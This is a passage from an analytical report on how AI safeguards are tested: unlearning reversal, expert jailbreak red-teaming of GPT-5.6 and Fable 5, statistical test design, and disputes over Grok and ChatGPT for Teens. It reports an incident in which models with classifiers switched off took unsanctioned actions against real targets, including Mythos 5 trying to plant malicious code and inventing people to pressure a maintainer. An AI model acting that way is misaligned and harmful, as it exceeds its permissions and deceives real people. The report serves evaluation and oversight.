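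Retraining on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the full capability without the password. Sometimes it also unlocked other skills that the researchers had locked separately. When they had no demonstrations and could only score the model's attempts, training on those scores often worked too, but less reliably. That lower reliability could be a problem with very capable models, because people may be unable to demonstrate a skill that exceeds their own.

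If a tester retrains a model on giraffe pictures after unlearning and it then draws giraffes, its knowledge of giraffes may have survived the unlearning, or it may have learned them again from the new pictures. To distinguish the two, Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, then tested them on other forgotten facts that nobody could work out from the first set (*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, 2024). The models regained 88 per cent of the accuracy they had before unlearning, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

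Later work supports this. Che, Casper and colleagues reported in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) that they could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of retraining, a tiny amount. A developer who claims to have removed a capability by unlearning should therefore have to show that the capability does not return after retraining.

Leaving the material out of the training data from the start seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models on data after removing text relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, but they could still use the information when it was in the prompt.

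### What happened when testers switched the safeguards off

Tests without safeguards can be dangerous, as AISI discovered in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the models open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. In ten of the runs, the models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, directed at real people and organisations.

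Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within about an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

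The missing classifiers were only part of the cause. AISI also blames the open internet access, the lack of live monitoring, and the lack of any instruction not to use the internet in this way. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible by legitimate means. It is unknown whether the classifiers would have stopped the models.

Cutting off internet access is also harder than it sounds. OpenAI (2026) describes a separate incident at Irregular, a company that tests the cyber skills of OpenAI's models. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The test's invented target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real website.

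AISI plans finer network controls and live monitoring. These should make such tests safer, but a model that can't download the tools an attacker would use may do worse in a test than it would in a real attack. Testers will have to accept some loss of realism or build simulations good enough to replace the internet.

### Is a blocked capability still available?

The evidence so far supports much of a common argument that blocking a capability does not disable it. The argument has three premises:

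1. The block leaves the capability in the model's weights.
2. Some input gets past the block and brings the capability out.
3. Somebody who wants the capability will find such an input at a cost they can bear.

If all three are true, the product can still do the forbidden thing for that person, and a claim that it "can no longer" do so is false.

Filters don't change a model's weights, so nobody seriously disputes that the capability remains behind them. A developer could reply that this is irrelevant because the public uses the filtered product. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* similarly argues that a score measured without the classifiers describes a version of Fable 5 that the public can't reach. This is a good answer to anyone who quotes the 88.4 per cent exploit rate as if every Fable 5 user could achieve it.

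A filter is a poor reason to ignore the weights, because a developer can loosen it overnight and thieves can steal the model. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. If a model never learned the skill, there is no capability behind the block. It is also doubtful that the capability remains intact behind safeguards like Fable 5's original hidden limits, which Anthropic describes as modifying the model's capabilities while it ran.

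Theoretical results on filters and years of successfully rewording blocked requests strongly support the claim that some input will get through. But an input that gets one forbidden answer may not bring out the whole capability. A serious cyberattack can take dozens of steps, and a filter can intervene at each. If every step had a 90 per cent chance of getting through, independently of the others, a 50-step attack would succeed only about once in 200 attempts. AISI's testers got answers to single cyber questions from Fable 5, but by launch they could not reliably get it to complete long tasks.

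Anthropic's first check on cyber requests is also a probe that reads the model's internal activity, a kind of safeguard that the proof about time-lock puzzles does not rule out. But real steps are not independent, because a technique that gets one step past the filter may work on the next. Attackers can also split a task up and start again after a block. AISI was still improving its attack when Fable 5 came out, so its early failures are weak evidence that no such input exists.

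The argument is most open to doubt on how much effort an attack takes. An attacker has no reason to spend days on Fable 5 if a weaker model or an ordinary hacking tool would do the job, and the developer may fix the gap before the attacker can benefit from it. The block would then have succeeded even though the capability was still in the weights and an input that reached it might exist, because nobody would find it worth the trouble.

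However, the premise requires only one person to do the work of breaking the block. If that person publishes the technique, everybody else can use it with little effort until the developer responds. Getting past a block can also take almost no effort from the start, as in January 2026, when reporters got sexualised pictures from Grok by asking in ordinary sentences. For a long autonomous attack with Fable 5, whether the premise holds depends on how much work skilled people need to break the block, and on whether they have to do it again for each new target.

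## How to design a test and read its numbers

Outsiders can rarely switch off a company's filters or retrain its model, but with ordinary accounts they can test whether a product still does what its developer says is blocked, and estimate how often. They need to choose the requests and count the results in a way that neither side can reinterpret afterwards.

### A protocol for the giraffe claim

Suppose the maker of an image generator announces that its product "can no longer draw giraffes". People can use the generator through an app, a website and an API. A tester could check the claim in seven steps.

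1. **Write down the claim and the pass mark before sending any requests.** The tester copies the maker's exact words, notes the date and asks the maker whether the block needs any special conditions to work. A picture will count as a giraffe if two of three graders call it one. The claim fails if the generator draws a giraffe and the tester can get it to do so again. The maker might later retreat to "hardly ever", so the tester also sets a second pass mark of 1 per cent.
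2. **Vary the requests.** The tester writes 25 wordings, with five each of plain requests, paraphrases, indirect descriptions, requests in other languages, and requests to add a giraffe to an existing photo. Each goes to all three surfaces, from a free account and a paid one.
3. **Repeat each request.** Image generators give different pictures in response to the same words. Sending everything twice makes 300 requests (25 × 3 × 2 × 2). Each one starts a new conversation, so that an earlier refusal can't influence a later answer.
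4. **Add harmless look-alikes and a comparison product.** Fifty requests for okapis, camels and cakes with "giraffe" in icing show how much else the block stops, and whether the generator is working at all. The tester also sends the 25 wordings to a rival generator that has no giraffe block. If the rival can't draw a giraffe from one of the riddles, the riddle is probably too obscure to test anything.
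5. **Grade the pictures blind.** A helper shuffles the pictures from both products and removes the file names. Graders who knew that a prompt had asked for the tallest land animal might see a giraffe in a blurry camel. The tester also reports how often the graders disagreed.
6. **Keep a log.** It should contain the prompt, the picture or error message, the response time, the date, the country, the surface, the account type and any version number or model name.
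7. **Test again later.** A few weeks afterwards, the tester sends the same 25 wordings and 25 new ones.

A test of a chatbot should include long conversations as well as single requests. Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, reported in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) that chatbots often gave appropriate replies to brief, clear mental health prompts but did much worse in longer conversations.

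### One giraffe against 300 refusals

If the maker said "cannot", one genuine giraffe disproves the claim. The tester should still try to reproduce it, because graders make mistakes and screenshots are easy to fake. If a prompt works one time in 50, a second tester who sends it 50 times has about a 36 per cent chance of getting no giraffe. With 150 attempts, that chance falls to about 5 per cent.

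No number of requests without a giraffe can prove that the true rate is zero, but they can put an upper limit on it. Suppose that none of the 300 requests produces a giraffe. If the true rate were 1 per cent, this would happen only about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is 0.049. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. Statisticians have a shortcut for finding this limit, called the rule of three, which is to divide three by the number of trials. By this rule, it would take about 30,000 requests without a giraffe to rule out a rate above one in ten thousand.

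A rate of 1 per cent can still matter, because somebody who tries 100 times will probably get at least one giraffe. If users sent 50,000 requests for giraffes a day, the generator would draw about 500.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but they are not, because the tester tried each of only 25 wordings 12 times. If the wording alone decided the result, all 12 attempts with the same wording would have the same result, and the tester would in effect have run 25 trials. The limit would then be about 11 per cent of wordings instead of 1 per cent of requests. The truth is probably somewhere in between, so trying new wordings is usually more informative than repeating old ones. Neither limit applies to kinds of request that the tester did not try.

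### When the tester chose the prompts

Now suppose that the generator draws six giraffes, all on the website and all from indirect descriptions. The tester could report several rates from the same results:

| Requests counted | Giraffes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 6 of 300 | 2 per cent |
| Indirect descriptions on every surface | 6 of 60 | 10 per cent |
| Indirect descriptions on the website | 6 of 20 | 30 per cent |

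All three figures are correct, but none is the rate at which ordinary users get giraffes. The first depends on how many of the 25 wordings were descriptions, so a tester who wanted a low figure could have added hundreds of plain requests. The last row is the most useful for judging the block, because a person who wants a giraffe will soon stop using the wordings that fail. But the tester picked that row after seeing the results, and the highest rate among many small groups is often high partly by luck, so a fresh set of descriptions is needed to confirm it.

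Rates measured on prompts the researcher chose are better suited to comparisons, such as between two products given the same requests, than to estimating how often something happens in ordinary use. That estimate requires a sample of what users actually ask. Usually only the developer has one, although the @Grok account's public replies gave AI Forensics a partial substitute.

### Did Grok improve in January?

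People can easily read too much into the apparent progress between Reuters' two batches of Grok prompts. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts (82 per cent) in mid-January 2026 and in 29 of 43 (67 per cent) at the end of the month.

The usual test for comparing two proportions starts by assuming that nothing changed. Grok complied 74 times in 98 across both batches, or 75.5 per cent. If that had been the true rate throughout, batches of these sizes would typically differ by about 8.8 percentage points (the standard error). The observed gap is 14.4 points, or 1.64 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in ten. This is a two-sided p of about 0.1, and by convention most researchers require a p below 0.05 before they call a difference significant.

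Grok may still have changed, because the figures are compatible with anything from a rise of about 3 percentage points to a fall of about 32. Reuters would have needed about 140 attempts in each batch to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 82 to 67 per cent.

Even these figures are too precise. The nine reporters wrote their own stories, so each person's attempts probably resembled one another, which usually makes the true uncertainty larger than the formula gives. The prompts also differed between the two batches. If the later ones were a little blunter, Grok could have refused more of them without any change by xAI. Resending the first 55 prompts with the same photos would have ruled out that explanation.

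The high rates themselves are much less doubtful. Whatever happened between the batches, Grok still complied with most of the second one.

### New wordings after a patch

If the giraffe tester reports that "the tallest land animal" gets past the block, the maker may simply add those words to a list. If the same request is then refused, that shows only that the maker dealt with the complaint. A fair retest needs new descriptions, preferably written by someone who doesn't know what the maker changed. It should also repeat the okapi and cake requests, because the patch may have widened the filter. Anthropic's figure of over 99 per cent for Fable 5's new classifier calls for the same caution, because the figure covers one reported technique.

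Publishing every prompt makes a test easy to check but lets the developer train its filter on the test. The tester could publish half of the prompts at first and the rest after using them in a retest. Until then, readers cannot check the unpublished half.

Researchers ran into several of these problems in 2024, when they tested chatbots' blocks on election questions. AI Forensics had found that Microsoft's Copilot chatbot made factual errors in 30 per cent of its answers to simple election questions. After this and other investigations, and a request for information from the European Commission, Microsoft and Google added "moderation layers" meant to make their chatbots refuse such questions.

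AI Forensics' *Chatbots* (2024) then tested how consistently these blocks worked. According to Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), the study covered three chatbots, ten languages, and the 2024 elections for the European Parliament and the American presidency. Google's Gemini applied its block 98 per cent of the time and Copilot only 50 per cent. The web version of ChatGPT had no additional election block. The results also differed considerably between languages, so conclusions from testing one chatbot in one language could have depended heavily on which chatbot and language were chosen.

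These percentages measure something different from the giraffe rates. A refusal counts as a success even if a voter only wanted to know the election date, so a block could be consistent but unhelpful.

A later AI Forensics test, *Searching for Moderation*, found that election moderation in ChatGPT's search feature was inconsistent and "non-deterministic", so the same request could get different treatment on different occasions. Testers who asked each question only once would have missed this. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* credits the organisation's research with making Copilot's election safeguards substantially more reliable in German. Finding out whether they also improved in the other languages would take a separate test.

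### The dispute over ChatGPT for Teens

People can still dispute whether a careful test measured the right thing. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced stronger protections for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI said that parents with linked accounts would receive "safety notifications in limited high-risk situations", and that it was adding alerts about eating disorders. Parents could also set Study Hours, when a tutoring mode would be "on by default".

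Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested the teen version of ChatGPT and rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), describes the teen version as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, not a separate model. Most of the tests checked whether these additions did what OpenAI had promised, such as alerting a parent. The logic is the same as for testing a block, except that here the product often fails by doing nothing when it should act.

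The institute followed much of the protocol above. It ran a set of prompts on teen accounts in July and early August and repeated them on the same kinds of accounts after the launch, sending more than 4,000 prompts in total. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 different mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical service. The institute set the pass mark at 95 per cent. It also showed OpenAI a draft before publication.

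Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused all explicit sexual role-play and generally did not help with self-harm or disordered eating. On the 201 crisis prompts, it responded as follows:

| What the answer included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33 per cent | 23 per cent |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68 per cent | 58 per cent |
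| A general medical resource | 46 per cent | 37 per cent |
| Any of these | 77 per cent | 74 per cent |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87 per cent | 94 per cent |

The margin of error for 201 prompts is about 6 points, so chance can't explain the gap between 74 and 95 per cent. But 95 per cent was the institute's standard, and OpenAI had not promised to meet it. Chance could easily produce the fall from 77 to 74 per cent. It would less easily produce the fall in hotlines, which has a p-value of about 0.03 if the prompts are treated as independent.

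The changes were probably not independent, because they clustered by subject. The share of answers naming a hotline fell from 63 to 3 per cent for depression but rose from 4 to 58 per cent for substance use. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so teen mode may not have caused the changes. Sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both periods would have helped separate the two explanations. The institute also did not calculate how often its graders agreed.

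The test included 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which were close to harmless look-alikes. The psychiatrists judged that none of these prompts needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one for 27 of them. A chatbot that added a hotline to every answer would get a perfect score on the crisis prompts, but teenagers might learn to ignore the hotline.

#### The missing alerts

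The strongest disagreement was about parental alerts. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They then posed as four invented teenagers and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for a few minutes to an hour, but no parent received an alert.

ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that "the bulk of their testing may have begun and concluded" before the parental controls were fully active. Linking can take several hours because OpenAI checks that it has the right parent. A representative said that this delay happens only once and that OpenAI has committed to sending later alerts within an hour, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The institute replied that some of its accounts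 had been linked for more than three hours, and it stood by its findings.

OpenAI's objection holds for the accounts that were not yet ready, although OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help page only after the tests, so parents could not have known about it either. For the other accounts, how much the result shows depends on how many there were, which the institute did not specify. If there were six, and none produced an alert, alerts could still work up to about 39 per cent of the time. That would be a poor rate for a safety feature, but it is well above zero. The date of each conversation also matters, because half of the invented teenagers had eating disorders and OpenAI switched on alerts for those only on 10 September.

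The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is, because alerts arrived only on accounts that had been used to discuss sensitive topics for weeks. But those accounts had presumably also been linked for much longer, and the two alerts after the launch came from a paid account, while the new accounts were free. The test therefore can't separate the effects of history, linking time and account type. A better test would link several accounts of the same type and leave them for two days. Half would then be used for a week of conversations on sensitive topics and the other half for a week of homework. After that, testers would make the same disclosure on every account.

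Tech Times UK's headline figure of two alerts across 450 prompts is also easy to misread. All 450 prompts came from one account after the launch. The psychiatrists judged that 251 of them needed a crisis resource, not that each should trigger an alert, since a parent would not want 251 messages. Both alerts arrived within an hour of the testing on suicide and eating disorders. It is more worrying that neither was repeated as those conversations went on.

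#### What OpenAI had promised

Other disagreements were about what the developer had promised. During Study Hours, teenagers could delete "@study" from the start of a message, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment. Fried (2026) reports in *Not safe for kids* that OpenAI considers this option intentional. The words "on by default" support OpenAI's position, and the institute agrees that the help page describes the feature accurately. The institute's test shows that Study Hours are weaker than many parents would assume, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's statement was false.

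OpenAI also said that it would automatically place people in the teen version if its system estimated that they were under 18 "or they state their age is between 13 and 17". Testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, on subjects such as puberty and middle school. ChatGPT never switched any of the accounts to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13 and it acknowledged this.

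OpenAI told Fried that its system deliberately uses several signals and can take up to two weeks to estimate a user's age, with some added protections in the meantime. The seven-day test was therefore too short to check the estimate. It was long enough to check OpenAI's statement about users stating their age, but only if that statement covers what users say in conversation and not just the age they give at registration. Asking OpenAI beforehand which it meant, and how long the system needed, would have avoided much of this dispute.

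On crisis referrals, OpenAI replied that its own, larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the period. Both findings could be correct. The number of hotlines shown would rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT or if more of them asked about suicide, and real conversations cover a different mix of subjects from the institute's prompts. To compare the two findings, outsiders would need to know how many conversations called for a hotline and how many of those included one.

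## Expert red teams and the cost of breaking a block

Testing a block with a fixed set of requests shows how often it fails on those requests, but much less about what a skilled person could do with a few days. For the most dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, developers therefore also use expert red teams, specialists who try to get past the safeguards by any means they can think of and record how much work it takes.

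Some assurances can only be tested by expert red teams. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises that its newest models are impossible to jailbreak. Anthropic wrote in its system card that it expected Fable 5's cyber classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. A tester could not check that claim by sending 300 prepared requests.

### Hours, breadth and remaining ability

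The most quoted measure is how many hours experts need to find a first universal jailbreak. A task-specific jailbreak unlocks a single task, so an attacker who has only that has to start again for the next one.

Developers disagree on how broad a jailbreak has to be to count as universal. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or harness (the software around a model) that lets somebody use the model as if it had no safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a lower first threshold: a single attack had to produce forbidden output on several examples. If an attack passed, OpenAI then tried it on longer tasks. The same attack could therefore count as a universal jailbreak at one company and only as progress towards one at the other.

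Testers also measure whether a jailbreak makes the model less capable. If a jailbroken image generator can draw giraffes only as stick figures, the block is still largely effective. OpenAI checked this with the best universal jailbreak from its own testing on CyberGym, a test in which a model has to reproduce known vulnerabilities in open-source software. With the blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, succeeded on 83.6 per cent of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0 per cent with it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability.

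With the safeguards on, the same attack succeeded 10.0 per cent of the time at first, and never after OpenAI strengthened them. The zero rate applies only to that attack, as with any retest of a reported wording.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the longest public record of such tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of similarly capable models without safeguards. On this evidence, no developer of these systems could truthfully have said that its product "cannot" do what the safeguards were meant to stop.

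The effort needed to break a block varied greatly between systems. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, while the later one took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

The British government's announcement of the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That goes further than the evidence, because AISI does not name the two systems or say that one replaced the other. AISI also found large gaps between recent models from different companies, so some of the difference may be between companies rather than generations.

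Each of these times also comes from a single test. If a team has the same chance of success in every hour it works, two equally strong safeguards would still produce times at least 40-fold apart in about 1 of 20 comparisons. So luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The change in the kind of attack is further evidence of progress, because anyone could have looked up the first attack.

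Progress was also uneven. AISI found that the same model could be much easier to jailbreak outside biology, and that basic techniques that anyone could find still worked on some systems. Models answered a few malicious requests without any jailbreak. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work each company had put into its defences. In data from a public attack competition, a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

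A model's greater ability can even help an attacker, who may be able to converse with the model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model does not understand. This is a practical example of the argument that a fast filter cannot understand everything a slower, more capable model can.

AISI also suggests that misuse is easier to block when the capability involved has few harmless uses. That would make misuse in cybersecurity harder to block than misuse involving biological weapons, because cyber defenders and attackers ask for much the same things.

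### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

AISI's tests of OpenAI's cyber safeguards in 2026 fit this expectation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including longer tasks where the model used tools over many steps.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify whether the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. Six hours is therefore how long an earlier version lasted, and we cannot tell from it whether the version released to the public was any stronger.

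OpenAI also reports that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from separate campaigns by outside red teams. This is evidence that OpenAI had fixed the jailbreaks those testers found, but it does not show how long it would have taken someone to find a new one.

Even for the earlier version, six hours is a rough measure. If the chance of success was the same in every hour, one success after six hours is compatible with a true average time to success of anywhere from about 1.6 to 237 hours.

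GPT-5.6, released in July, provides better evidence because AISI attacked it repeatedly, reporting its jailbreaks and trying again after OpenAI improved the safeguards. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some of these jailbreaks let the model complete long vulnerability discovery and exploit development tasks, and did not appear to reduce its performance on public hacking tests.

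Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the reported jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The repeated successes suggest OpenAI was blocking individual attacks faster than it was removing the weakness behind them. But OpenAI does not report how many hours each round took, so readers can't tell whether the later rounds were harder.

Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch, but it doesn't say how many jailbreaks they found or how long each one took.

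OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and says it aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. AISI's testers found one in a few hours, which counts against a claim to have achieved this, unless that is considerable time or the testers had an unusual advantage. OpenAI's monitoring system also caught only 80.6 per cent of a deliberately difficult set of high-risk cyber examples. An attacker could learn from the requests it misses, although real requests would be a different mixture from the test set.

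These results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes new versions of two GPT-5.6 models with the same set of safeguards as the July versions, which stayed in use in some products. The safeguards may not be equally strong on both versions, because OpenAI trains separate classifiers to read each model's internal activity. Somebody would have to repeat the attacks on the August versions to find out.

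### Behind Fable 5's 1,000 hours

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that an external bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. This sounds much stronger than six hours, but Anthropic's system card shows that most of the testing was on another model. The card also lists several other outside tests.

| Testers | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
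|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two task-specific ones |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5's final cyber safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five more on another technique | A working Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
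| 10a Labs | The classifiers, on a ransomware task | About 20 hours | No success |

Anthropic estimated the 1,000 hours from the number of attempts in the public contest, which works out to 36 seconds per attempt. At the same pace, the 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 itself would represent about 20 hours, although the invited testers may have worked more slowly. Opus 4.8 had the same classifier as Fable 5, and its internal probe used the same training data, but Anthropic had trained that probe for a different model.

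The rule of three would put the average time to a universal jailbreak at no less than about 330 hours if every hour had the same chance of success, but hours in a public contest don't. A thousand people who spend an hour each will probably try many of the same obvious ideas. A team that works for several days can build on a partial success, as AISI did when it extended its first attack from single questions to longer tasks.

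AISI's first result also shows that whether an attack counts as a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. The attack elicited answers in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which might have met OpenAI's first threshold. Anthropic said in its launch post only that outside organisations had found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks", meaning long tasks that the model carries out by itself, and it acknowledged AISI's progress. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote more broadly that nobody had discovered any universal jailbreak for Fable 5. This is consistent with Anthropic's strict definition, but a reader who had OpenAI's threshold in mind could take it to mean more than the tests had shown.

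Within days of Fable 5's launch, people were arguing about what had been broken. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed claims of a prompt-based jailbreak of the model.

The contest does support the narrower conclusion that casual attacks on safeguards of this kind rarely succeed. Anthropic had chosen tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so failures were more likely due to the block than to a lack of ability. The 100,000 attempts produced only two task-specific jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks that defenders might also need to do.

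An internal comparison supports the same conclusion and avoids the problem of differing testers. Anthropic ran the same AI red-teaming agent against several of its models, with a limit of 400 turns per attempt. The agent got Opus 4.7 to complete 73 per cent of the tasks, Opus 4.8 57 per cent and Fable 5 5 per cent. This is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were stronger than its predecessors' against that attacker, but it doesn't show how they compare with OpenAI's.

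The evidence on Anthropic's figure of "several days" is mixed. For single questions, the safeguards lasted a few hours against AISI. For long tasks, they were still mostly holding after more than two days, when the product launched. Trajectory Labs' testers got the model to exploit a real browser vulnerability, so the absence of a universal jailbreak should not be taken to mean that there are no serious ones.

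CAISI's view that the old and new safeguards were both extraordinarily strong adds some support. CAISI belongs to the department that had imposed the export controls, so it was not simply repeating a partner's marketing. But the wording comes from Anthropic, which doesn't report the hours spent testing, the number of testers or the success rate, so readers can't use it to rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6.

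Outsiders also have few ways to check the underlying figures. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* could not independently reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. The bounty estimate would be easier to judge if Anthropic published how long each participant worked and which tasks they tried.

### Do the hours measure the safeguards or the testers?

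AISI warned against comparing its Fable 5 results with its tests of other safeguards. It had little time before the launch and had to adapt its methods to long tasks, so the hours it reported include time spent preparing a new kind of test.

The time needed to break a block also depends on the attackers' experience. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. OpenAI notes that outside red-teamers who return for each launch build up knowledge and techniques, so they could break a new model faster than the last even if its safeguards were better. If the same team did both tests, an increase in hours is therefore stronger evidence that the safeguards improved than a decrease is that they got worse. A developer could make the comparison fairer by asking the team to attack the old and new versions in the same week, with the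 same time limit.

Red teams can break a block much faster when the developer gives them unusual access. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed AISI the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that judged each conversation, and the classifiers' labels as they appeared. An ordinary attacker sees only whether an answer arrives, and would probably need more time to find the same weakness.

Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty had less access than a paying customer. They could not use the API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and could not rewind a conversation after a block. The 1,000 hours therefore probably overstate the effort an outsider would need, while the GPT-5.6 results probably understate it. The difference between six hours and 1,000 is weak evidence about which company had the better safeguards.

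Real attackers also risk a ban if they try too often. A red team that can fail hundreds of times without losing its account does not test this protection. But criminals have no launch deadline, and several groups can work on the problem at once. AISI has also shown that automated attacks can find universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, so measuring only human hours may overstate the effort an attack requires.

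The hours needed to break a block still matter even if every block eventually fails. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can delay the point at which a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. Defenders can use the delay to repair software or prepare in other ways. Its length depends partly on how soon weaker models catch up, which a company can't prevent by improving its own filters.

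Comparable figures for the newest models are hard to find. None of the red-team posts AISI had listed by 23 November 2026 is about how long it takes to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or Fable 5.2. Its September post on GPT-6 Astra is about attacks the model carried out without permission in simulations. The safeguards on these models may still have been tested, since AISI's findings on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 appeared in the developers' own system cards.

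## Who is able and allowed to test

How much a test can establish depends partly on who runs it and on what terms. AISI could attack GPT-5.6 in several rounds because OpenAI had given it access, and the public learned the results from OpenAI's own system card. A journalist with an ordinary account doesn't need an invitation and can publish every answer, but can't see the filters or logs behind it.

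### Four positions

| Position | Usual access | What the tester can establish | What the tester usually can't establish | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | The public product | That the block failed, and how often on the tester's own requests | Why it failed, or how often it fails for other people | Free, within the law and the terms of service |
| Approved researcher | Versions the developer supplies, sometimes without safeguards | What the model can do without the block | Whether the product on sale has the same block | Often needs the developer's approval |
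| Government institute | Similar, sometimes with the filter's rules and labels | How long the block lasts against experts | How often it fails in ordinary use | Often a summary in the developer's system card |
| Assessor inside the company | Internal records, tools and staff, as agreed | Whether the filter runs everywhere it should, and how often it misses real requests | Anything outside the agreed scope | After the company's redactions |

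Suppose the maker of the giraffe generator says its filter stops 99 per cent of requests for giraffes. An ordinary user can find a giraffe that got through. An approved researcher with an unfiltered copy can show how well the model draws giraffes and how many of a set of test prompts the filter stops. But only someone with the company's logs can check the 99 per cent figure against users' actual requests, and they would still have to work out which of the unblocked requests were for giraffes.

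Approved researchers get their best evidence from models without safeguards. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside organisations had tested its models on cybersecurity and biosafety with and without safeguards. In return, testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy.

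According to excerpts from its contracts, OpenAI treats the outputs of any model version as confidential if it has not released that version by the planned publication date. A company will rarely release an unfiltered version of a commercial model, so testers are most likely to need permission to publish the results that show most clearly what a filter is blocking. OpenAI does give permission, and it approved a report on GPT-5 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. OpenAI also offers to pay all its assessors and never makes payment depend on the result, but an organisation that hopes to test the next model still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

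Some checks are too large for most outsiders to run. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It asked outside assessors to review this work instead of repeating it, because few organisations have the necessary equipment. OpenAI changed its procedure in response to their comments, but the assessors still relied on OpenAI's measurements.

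A government institute can compare several companies' systems. But AISI did not name the two systems in its published comparison, so customers could not use it to choose between products. An institute also depends on the developer for a working copy, which is why AISI could not verify OpenAI's final fix for GPT-5.5. After AISI's incident in July 2026, developers may be more careful about supplying models without classifiers, even to a government.

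### Testing without an invitation

Most of the tests of Grok came from people with ordinary accounts, who take some risk by testing. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that probing for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies. Many companies promise not to pursue people who report security flaws, but those promises may not protect someone who reports a jailbreak, because their reporting programmes often exclude jailbreaks.

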